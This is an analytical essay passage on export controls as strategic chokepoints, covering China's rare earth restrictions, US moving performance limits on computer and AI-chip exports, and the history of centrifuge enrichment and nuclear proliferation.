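In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its limits on exports of rare earths, which almost no other country then produced. Alfaro and colleagues report that world prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. The United States challenged the limits at the World Trade Organization in 2012, and China relaxed them in 2015 after a ruling. It is less clear how much China withheld. RFF cites research that found only minimal reductions in exports. If so, buyers were reacting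 largely to the fear of a shortage.

New mines and substitution were important in ending the rare earth crisis, which the political scientist Eugene Gholz analysed in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014). Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, used the episode as a model case of how a market can adjust to sanctions. Japan's government put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, and worked with Japanese industry to reduce consumption. The IEA reports that this brought Japan's total demand for rare earths 30 per cent below its 2010 level. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and others announced efforts to make products with fewer rare earths or none.

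To see how widespread the response was, Alfaro and colleagues collected patents from around the world that mentioned rare earths and used a language model to identify those that improved how industries use the materials. Such patents surged outside China after 2010. Exports from industries more dependent on rare earths also did better than other exports from the same countries. Between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018, yearly export growth rose by an extra 0.35 percentage points for an industry one standard deviation more dependent than average. The effect was largest in Europe and Japan, while industries that used rare earths in China had no similar gain.

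That is good evidence that a restriction can strengthen the foreign industries it hurts. In the economists' model, the losses outside China are large when technology is held fixed, but new technology cancels almost all of them. However, the study covers companies that use rare earths, so it does not show that anyone outside China learned to refine them cheaply. Progress in refining was much slower.

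By 2024, new mines elsewhere had reduced China's share of rare-earth mining from a near-monopoly to 60 per cent. But China still did 91 per cent of the refining, and its share of production of the strongest type of magnet had risen from about 50 per cent in 2005 to 94 per cent.

| Stage | China's share in 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing producers there could meet |
|---|---|---|
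| Mining | 60% | about 50% |
| Refining | 91% | about 25% |
| Magnets | 94% | well below 20% |

The figures in the right-hand column, also from the IEA, account for existing producers' planned expansions. Carnegie China (2025) also concludes that leverage comes more from processing and refining than from owning the ore.

China may have dominated rare earth refining for so long because refining is hard, or because others had little reason to pay for it once Chinese supplies were cheap again. Molycorp, which had revived the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015, and a lender who remembered that would hesitate to fund a refinery. This experience fits RFF's account of short restrictions, and it makes China's dominance weaker evidence of a technical barrier than it seems.

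### The controls of 2025

China used the chokepoint again in April 2025, in response to American tariffs and chip controls. It began requiring export licences for seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, and yttrium, which is used in coatings for jet engines and chipmaking equipment. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers temporarily cut production or closed plants. In October China announced controls on five more elements and on foreign products containing Chinese material, then suspended them in November as part of a truce with the United States.

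The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but China has extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licences remain in force. Presidents Trump and Xi made no headway on the restrictions in September, Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. They also made none when they met on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

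RFF had expected China to avoid a long restriction, and in October 2025 it took the quick easing of the April controls as a sign of this. That was half right. China suspended the wider package, but the licensing requirements have now lasted 20 months. ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* suggests that if the United States is eventually going to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths, China has an incentive to use the controls more often and extract concessions before then.

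Yttrium shows how tight a chokepoint can be. On 17 November 2026 high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Japan's imports of the oxide from China fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, as Wang (2026) reports in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. Other suppliers did not make up the difference, so Japan's total imports fell by about 70 per cent. Two North American coating companies had to halt some production. The Japanese chipmaker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI said their output had not suffered, though this may be because large customers often hold stocks.

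A price gap of more than 180-fold should give smugglers a strong incentive, so its persistence suggests that they have not been able to move much. Wang notes that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear the goods will end up with a restricted user.

The main obstacle for buyers is a lack of working plants and people who can run them, rather than money. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 per cent, and that supplying the world outside China with magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. One important magnet treatment has only one equipment supplier outside China, whose machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China also tried to protect its advantage directly in 2025,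 by barring skilled staff and proprietary technology from going to foreign projects. The Bucy panel had recommended much the same emphasis on know-how half a century earlier.

Governments are now spending much more than they did after 2010 to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American commitments. The US Defense Department bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its main magnet materials for ten years, so that another fall in prices would not ruin it. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities, at a plant in Malaysia. Japan had begun investing in such projects in 2011, about 14 years earlier.

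The effort has started to reduce the leading country's share of rare earth refining, which fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. Diversifying the supply of yttrium will take longer. An American company delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in November 2026, but Lynas plans to start production only in 2028, and a French refiner expects its first Brazilian raw material the same year.

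This case partly supports both sides. Buyers found new mines and learned to use less, as the critics would predict. But a control on refining still caused serious shortages fifteen years after China first gave everyone a warning. A government would have done badly by restricting the ore, which other countries also have, and much better by restricting the skill of separating it.

### What a temporary barrier is worth

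Defenders of controls on costly inputs can accept much of this and still think the controls worthwhile. In the worked example, the substitute process cuts the shelf life from 48 years to 21, but 21 years is a long time to keep a dangerous capability from someone. China's hold on refining may be much weaker by 2035, but CSIS observes that it has repeatedly forced the United States to negotiate and limited US use of tariffs and export controls.

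Nuclear weapons are the defenders' best example of a useful delay. The Diplomat's *Why Nuclear Weapons Don't Spread Quickly* (2013) counts at least seven countries that developed some nuclear weapons capability in the three decades after Hiroshima. In the nearly four decades that followed, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did so, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

The count does not show whether technical barriers or motives did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If Kemp is right that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, the spread slowed just as the weapons became easier to build, which suggests that motives were the main restraint in the later period. But the treaties and alliances that shaped those motives took time to build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bombs, while the technology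 was still a barrier for most states.

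## The case for controlling the cheapening product with a moving limit

A government that only wants to stay ahead can restrict something that gets cheaper every year, as long as it keeps raising the limit. It might let any country buy ordinary computers, for example, and require a licence only for the most powerful few per cent. As computers improve, the government raises the limit, so foreign buyers can eventually get every machine, but always some years late.

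Supporters can also argue that a control on a product takes effect at once. A ban on chips stops the next delivery, while a ban on chipmaking machines leaves the target with the ones it already owns, which may go on making chips for years. Chips already delivered stay in use too, but computers age quickly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports one supercomputer maker's claim that customers removed half of its machines within four years.

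Some technologies also have no costly input to restrict. By the mid-1990s engineers could link ordinary workstations into a cluster with standard networks and free software, none of which was easy to control. The example also counts against product controls, because the workstations were themselves products that were hard to control.

### The arithmetic of a moving limit

Suppose that the computing performance a dollar buys doubles every T years. To keep the same share of machines under control, a government has to raise its limit at the same pace:

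limit after t years = starting limit × 2^(t/T)

If performance at a given price doubles every two years, the limit has to rise 32-fold over ten years to keep pace. If the government leaves the limit unchanged, a machine at the limit that cost $1 million at the start will cost about $31,000 at the end, and office equipment will require a license.

A moving limit preserves the gap between the leader and everyone else, but it eventually allows the sale of computers at any fixed level of performance. In Toner's terms, it protects a frontier target and gives up fixed-capability targets one after another. If the limit is an eighth of the performance of the fastest machine, foreign buyers stay three doublings, or six years, behind. If a weapons designer needs a computer five times as powerful as the limit allows, that computer can be sold freely after 2 × log₂ 5, or about 4.6, years.

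### Which computers a government can control

The longest test of a moving limit is the US control on high-performance computers, which was meant to keep them from weapons designers and codebreakers abroad. Until the mid-1980s the United States licensed nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Personal computers made this impossible because manufacturers worldwide were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of the most powerful machines, which they listed by name and which numbered about ten. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

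An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government never adopted an index, and usually moved the limit after industry complained. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked for a higher limit because the company's workstations exceeded the existing one.

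In 1995 the Commerce Department paid for the study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, which Stanford University published. It treats controllability as a matter of degree that depends on several features of a computer:

- **Size.** Small machines are easier to move and need no special room or cooling.
- **Price.** Below about $500,000, many universities and company departments could buy a machine from their own budgets, so the market was much larger.
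- **Number installed.** Companies thought they would lose track of their machines somewhere between 200 and several thousand units.
- **Sales channels.** A maker that sells directly knows its customers, but one that sells through dealers may not.
- **Age.** Owners resell old machines, often without telling the maker.
- **Ease of upgrading.** An owner who can insert extra processors can turn a legal purchase into a machine above the limit.

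These features determine the most powerful computer that officials can't control. The lowest workable limit is the performance of that machine or of the best machine already available in the target countries, whichever is higher. Goodman and colleagues put this limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The Silicon Graphics Challenge was a typical uncontrollable machine. Its maker had sold several thousand, many through dealers, and a buyer could start with a small version and add processors later. The researchers thought that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after the first shipment, once a second-hand market had developed.

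To be useful, a limit must also be lower than the computing power that some important jobs require. The researchers asked weapons designers and other military users for the least powerful computer that could do each job. The minimum for a given job doesn't rise over time, and better software tends to lower it. One group of research uses needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have been both enforceable and useful in 1995.

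Goodman and colleagues expected the lowest workable limit to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put both groups of uses out of reach of any control. They also guessed that officials had already lost control of the computers needed for most military uses, or would by 2000. After that, the control would be worth having only if new uses kept appearing at higher performance levels. They wanted the government to check this at least once a year.

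### A thousandfold rise

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the limits that followed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The table gives the level above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a licence.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | One number replaced the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Export promotion and faster workstations |
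| January 1996 | 7,000 | The Stanford estimate of what officials could control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid technical change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Rapid technical change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Rapid technical change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The spread of clusters |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Expected sales of servers with 32 processors |

From 1996 to 2000 military buyers faced a lower limit, which began at 2,000 MTOPS. The Stanford researchers would have expected this limit to fail because it was less than half the level they thought enforceable, and embarrassing cases soon followed. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor reportedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. The machine was returned to the United States that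 November.

Congress responded by slowing increases in the limit. A 1997 law required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China. The president could raise that level only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

The limit rose about 970-fold between June 1991 and January 2002, equivalent to doubling every 13 months. Doubling every two years would have raised it only about 40-fold. Part of the difference arose because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine as well as faster ones. The starting limit was also too low. In 1992, China tested a computer about twice as powerful as the limit allowed, and India introduced one nearly eight times as powerful.

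Raising the limit saved work. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. If the 1996 limit had stayed in place, many ordinary desktops would have needed a licence by 2004, when most new ones ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

The concessions were real too. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and after January 1996 most foreign buyers could import that much computing power without a licence. This didn't give China an F-22, since China's difficulty was in making the engines.

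### What the auditors found

The law required GAO to review each increase and check whether the president had listed the possible military uses of such computers, assessed the effect on national security and shown that other countries already sold them. GAO repeatedly found the justification inadequate.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled single machines. Engineers had built clusters of freely available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. A research centre in India also had a cluster made from such parts. According to the report, government and industry experts widely agreed that MTOPS was an outdated measure.

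The 2002 increase looks the weakest. Officials had justified the 190,000 MTOPS limit by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and they named ten companies they expected to make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors asked all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The Commerce Department had taken the prediction from industry without independently verifying it. The Stanford researchers had thought that a machine became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, but the government lifted controls on one that most of the named companies had not begun to make.

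The government also did not check what it was giving up. Defense Department officials told GAO that the market and enforceability, rather than military uses, had determined the limit. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the department's own computing needs. GAO thought this was a reason to study properly the harm that exporting such computers might do, but it could equally mean that the control no longer protected much. In 2001, companies applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved all but one.

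The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but said clusters had made powerful computers impossible to control anyway. The Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine. Each had a point, since Goodman and colleagues had found that clusters did well on problems that divide into separate pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange data. Experts at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one. A cluster's MTOPS score therefore overstated what its owner could do with it.

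### A new measure

In 2006 the government changed the measure as well as the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure, MTOPS, did not separate cheap machines built from mass-market chips from the specialised vector computers that mattered most for weapons work. A vector computer applies one instruction to many numbers at once. MTOPS also counted simple operations that any multimedia chip could do, which overstated the scientific performance of cheap machines by up to a factor of two.

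The new measure, weighted teraflops, counts only high-precision operations, in trillions a second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector computer needed a licence above 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and any other machine above 2.5 (0.75 ÷ 0.3). In effect, the government had given up controlling the cheap machines and kept a tighter limit on those that few companies made. It chose the level partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

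This was a better design, although GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again not fully met the three legal requirements. Keeping the limits up to date also remained difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had repeatedly overlooked one 500-MTOPS figure in the licensing rules when they raised the main limit. In December 2009 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on another increase, but according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the president's report reached Congress 14 months later, in February 2011.

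### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the idea behind these limits. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan 2022), he said the United States had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

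Officials could use the old aim to decide when to raise a limit, but the new aim of a larger lead gives them no reason to raise it at all. If they freeze the limit while the leader's products double in performance every two years, the gap grows 32-fold in a decade. The price of an item at the limit falls just as fast, so more people buy it, more dealers sell it and more units end up on the second-hand market. Small, cheap goods are still hard to track under the new aim, as the leakage of AI chips since 2022 has shown.

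Some members of Congress want to bring back a moving limit but set it differently. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed in a letter that the limit on AI chips be tied to the best chip China can make in quantity, instead of the best American one (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could then sell China chips slightly better than its own. Moolenaar argued that this would keep Chinese customers dependent on American companies while the gap with the United States grew.

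The letter also proposed keeping China's total AI computing power below 10 per cent of America's, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The old computer controls had no such cap, which is why clusters undermined them. *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes a bill that would let companies export chips with up to 110 per cent of the performance of those an adversary already makes in quantity, defined as enough to meet at least a quarter of its yearly demand. Officials would normally refuse sales that raised the adversary's AI hardware above 5 per cent of the American total.

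Tying the limit to what China can make for itself makes sense, because a ban on chips it can already make achieves little. But the proposed limit doesn't account for Goodman and colleagues' second test, which was what smugglers and dealers could supply anyway. If Chinese chipmaking stalled, the limit would stay where it was while chips at that level became cheaper and easier to smuggle. The limit would also depend on American intelligence about Chinese factories, which is harder to check than a product catalogue.

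### Objections from the other two positions

People who prefer to control costly inputs argue that a moving limit is useless against a danger that stays the same. In a 2001 report cited by GAO, the US nuclear weapons agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's bomb designers. The export limit was already above that figure, although it was set in theoretical performance, which is usually higher than effective performance. An old computer remains just as useful for the same design problem, even if American laboratories have far better ones. A control on uranium does not have this weakness and needs no yearly review.

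They could add that computers did have a costly input, the factories that make processors. Russia, China and India increasingly built their parallel computers from Western chips, because a competitive processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture. But by the 1990s those chips were on sale everywhere, so controlling the factories could have worked only if the chips had been controlled too.

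Those who doubt that any barrier lasts think that a moving limit mostly follows the market, and that its supporters credit it with a lead that would exist anyway. They can point to Sullivan's own example of success, his claim that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. The sanctions had raised Russia's costs, but Russia had found a substitute.

India is a better example of a control that encouraged people to escape it. In 1986 its weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer under safeguards so strict that Indian scientists outside the bureau could not use it. Frustrated by the restrictions and the high price, Indian engineers built their own parallel machines from commercial chips. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 machines from the best-known series, the Param, including some in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain.

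Even so, Goodman and colleagues expected such builders to trail American practice by at least several months, and probably by years for the most advanced systems. Chip companies gave technical help to their biggest customers first, and good software for parallel machines was hard to write. Those disadvantages would have remained without any export limit, so the control can't explain the whole American lead.

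## Has fissile material stayed the hard part of making a bomb?

Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) puts US spending on the Manhattan Project at about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched the uranium, cost $1,188 million (63 per cent), and Hanford in Washington State, which made the plutonium, cost $390 million (21 per cent). Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, cost $74 million (4 per cent). Together, the two sites that produced the fissile material cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos.

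A later bomb program would not have needed to divide its spending the same way. In 1942 nobody knew which method of making fissile material would work, so the Manhattan Project paid for three methods of enrichment as well as plutonium reactors. Los Alamos also had many of the world's best physicists, and their salaries are a poor measure of how hard they would be to replace. Even so, one enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost about $512 million, seven times as much as Los Alamos.

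### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from published sources. It wanted to learn how far a country could get without secret information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the analysts' term for whichever states might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified American documents, has released the heavily censored records.

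The design had to be credible and have a "militarily significant" yield. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid anything secret. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have given away an answer.

Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of effort. Dobson and Pipkorn chose a plutonium weapon of the Nagasaki type because the harder problem appealed to them more, although the team thought it could have finished a uranium weapon of the Hiroshima type much sooner. After a "hypothetical test" on paper in April 1967, Dobson and Selden spent about a year briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, had finally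 told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

An appendix to their report estimated the cost of the rest of the programme. The largest expense was the plutonium. For a country making five to ten weapons a year, the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build (roughly $600 million at today's prices) and another $10 million a year to run. The plants would employ several hundred people, who would do more work in a week than it had taken to design the weapon.

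Two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote that the laboratory's calculations did not match the physicists' figures and that confidence in the design's yield was unwarranted. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) therefore treats the outcome as undetermined. It also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to perform as planned. Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had succeeded, but censors have removed the passages that might show whether it did.

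Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have designed a bomb, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They didn't have to build their design, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test. North Korea's first test, in 2006, shows that a state can have the material and still struggle to make a weapon work. The American government estimated that it yielded less than a kiloton, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima.

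The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about early bomb designs could not hold back a country with capable scientists for long. It supports the Acheson-Lilienthal report's choice to control uranium, at least while enrichment remained a huge undertaking.

### How enrichment became smaller

For about two decades after the war, the main method of enrichment was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. The gas centrifuge gradually replaced it. The table compares the two methods, using Kemp's description in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, measurements from Wood and colleagues, and a 1960 study summarised in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

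| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak of the Oak Ridge plant | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Electricity for a plant | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of megawatts | About 4 megawatts |
| Electricity per square metre of floor | 10,000 watts | About 160 watts |
| Appearance | Very large industrial site | Ordinary industrial building |

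The first two rows exaggerate the difference, because the diffusion plants supplied a large arsenal and the centrifuge plant makes material for only a few bombs. But diffusion was hard on a small scale, so a country that wanted only a few bombs could not build a cheap version. The third row adjusts for size, and the gap is still about sixtyfold. A centrifuge plant uses about as much power for its floor area as a restaurant or canteen, and Wood and colleagues conclude that heat-sensing cameras cannot pick it out.

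That may be too pessimistic about places that intelligence agencies already watch. Montgomery writes in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, that heat probably revealed Kangson, a secret North Korean enrichment site. Plutonium is also still hard to make in secret, because a reactor gives off a lot of heat and radioactive traces. The barrier has therefore fallen much further for uranium than for plutonium.

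Controls on plutonium helped make uranium more attractive. In the 1970s the United States gave up extracting plutonium from its own spent civilian fuel and encouraged others to do the same. It also promoted power reactors that are poorly suited to making weapons-grade plutonium. As Kemp explains in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), those reactors run on enriched uranium, which gave many countries a peaceful reason to want centrifuges. That reason grew stronger in 1973, when the United States briefly stopped taking new orders for enrichment.

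### Twenty years of trying to contain the centrifuge

The Manhattan Project considered centrifuges and abandoned them because they kept breaking down. The Soviet Union solved the problem by 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists, among them Gernot Zippe. After Zippe's release in 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

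The United States had already blocked one export in 1954, when Brazil tried to buy three centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied. The State Department called the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", although the machines were so weak that they would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb. By 1960 Zippe's work had made the danger more serious. According to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015), the commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that anyone could keep the technology secret but thought it "worth trying". Over the next year the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands informally agreed to classify their centrifuge research.

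By late 1966, only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge secrets, while more than 500,000 had clearance for nuclear weapons information. The centrifuge programme was much smaller, which explains some of the gap, but the US government clearly took the secret seriously.

The American government acted too late to keep centrifuge research secret. Between 1958 and 1960 it had released Zippe's reports to the public, partly because officials doubted the Soviet design and partly because classifying a foreigner's work was awkward. Over the next two decades Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil all started centrifuge programmes. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski, almost all of them used the American reports as their starting point. British experts had warned in 1960 that enough research was public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could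 still make bomb material.

Secrecy did more to protect the advanced machines, until 1975. That year A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, copied the blueprints of Urenco, the enrichment company owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

### What the forecasters expected

In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the government, estimated how long different kinds of country would need to make bomb material with centrifuges. It concluded that, in general, building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult". Its second study, in March 1964, drew on four more years of American research. During that time, a team of no more than 15 people had built a working set of machines in about 15 months.

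| Type of country | Examples from the 1964 study | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without American knowledge | 1964 estimate, with some American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Sweden, Japan, West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, India, Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

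The second study was more cautious about countries working alone, perhaps because Union Carbide had by then faced the practical problems itself. It also estimated that some leaked knowledge of the American work would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate one two. For the poorest countries, that knowledge was part of a package, with advisers and equipment, that made the project possible.

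By these estimates, secrecy and export controls would delay most industrial states by a few years. The forecasters expected them to prevent only the least developed states from building a bomb.

### What happened in five countries

The five best-known centrifuge programmes since then all had foreign help. Most of the dates below come from Wood and colleagues and from Kemp's chapter, but the dates for North Korea's machines come from Montgomery.

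| Country | Centrifuge work began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | About 1975 | Enough uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s |
| Iran | Mid-1980s | First complete set of linked machines in 2006 |
| Libya | 1980s | No working plant, and abandoned the programme in 2003 |
| Iraq | 1987 | Tested a machine shortly before the war of January 1991, which ended the effort |
| North Korea | 1990s | Made its own machines by about 2009, after testing a plutonium bomb in 2006 |

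Pakistan fits the forecast well. The 1964 study listed it among the non-industrial countries, which were predicted to need nine years with outside help, and it took about ten. Iran needed roughly twenty years to reach a much earlier stage, although it suspended work for part of that time during negotiations. Libya made no progress in about as long. Iraq's program ended too early to compare with the forecast, and North Korea made its first bomb without centrifuges.

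Kemp and Montgomery both argue that Khan's help often slowed programmes down, contrary to Union Carbide's assumption that foreign help would speed them up. The stolen drawings were incomplete and showed a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped plans for a simpler centrifuge to build it and took six years to finish the design, while countries that worked alone on simple machines took about two years on average. Khan later sold the same design to Iran and Libya, and said that both lacked the infrastructure and trained people to use it. This is consistent with the Bucy panel's judgment that drawings are a much less effective way to transfer technology than teaching.

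Buying from Khan also exposed customers to the Western intelligence agencies that were watching him. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that his network was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Because the customers used the same parts, discovering one programme revealed details of the others, and this knowledge later helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges.

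Help from people who understood centrifuges well was more useful. Iraq's programme floundered until German engineers joined it, and Kemp thinks Iraq could have had a plant sooner because of them. One experienced engineer willing to work abroad may therefore matter more than a leaked blueprint.

### Kemp's count of successes

Kemp included the countries that rarely make the news and found that centrifuge development had been much faster. The chapter covers 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, and 17 of them began with small, simple machines. Fourteen developed them without foreign assistance "to a level suitable for making weapons". (Kemp told MIT News that the research covered 21 programmes, and Nextgov gives the same figure.) The unaided programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months to develop a basic machine to the point of mass production, with a standard deviation of 11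 months. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but never had more than six people working on its programme.

A country counts as successful here if it had a machine that could be mass-produced and was good enough for weapons work. It need not have built a full plant, enriched any uranium to weapons grade or made a bomb. Kemp regards mass production as a larger job than development but technically easier, and it would still take money, workers and time. The 25 months are therefore not directly comparable with Union Carbide's estimates, which covered the time until a plant could supply enough uranium for a weapon.

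Many of the 14 were also rich or had strong scientific institutions. A small British team's success in 1961 does not prove that a poor country could do the same today, even with better machine tools and more published research. Kemp accepts that poor management held back Libya, and possibly Iraq.

Kemp has shown that many states could probably make a bomb using simple centrifuges they developed alone, but no state is known to have made its first bomb this way. Pakistan is the only one whose first bomb came from centrifuges of any kind, and it began with stolen plans. China and South Africa used other enrichment methods for their first bombs, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Israel, India and North Korea started with plutonium.

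Kemp can answer that such a programme would be hard to notice. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and American intelligence learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years later. China's programme began in 1961 and remained in doubt for decades. Both countries were among the most closely watched in the world. But both already had nuclear weapons or soon would, so their success in hiding a plant is stronger evidence of the limits of spying than of the danger that a new nuclear state could emerge by surprise. A state that tested a bomb, or used one to threaten its neighbours, would reveal itself.

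If Kemp is right, closing the black market could make secret weapons programmes harder to detect. States that can no longer buy Khan's flawed design may build a simpler machine themselves and avoid the suppliers who used to expose them. No known programme has done this since Khan's network closed, but outsiders wouldn't know about one that had stayed secret.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

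In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. Knox and Squassoni (2021) add that several other countries gave up covert programmes.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why there are so few nuclear states when the number capable of building the bomb keeps growing. Montgomery, who quotes the question, thinks people pay too much attention to the moment a technology leaks. After that, a state must still put the technology to use, fit it into the rest of its programme and withstand the sanctions, inspections and sabotage that often follow. Montgomery cites one count in which governments shared sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, but judges that these transfers had only limited success. In later work, Hymans puts much of the blame for failed programmes on how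 some rulers manage their scientists.

Few countries have nuclear weapons, which is evidence against any simple claim that cheap enrichment leads to many bombs. It does not show that controls on material worked, because several different things kept countries from building bombs.

Sweden, Japan, Australia and West Germany all developed centrifuges but never built a bomb, so fissile material cannot have been their main obstacle. Montgomery says their weapons efforts never got past exploration, and attributes this to weak motives. Sweden's exploration went a long way, further than Japan's.

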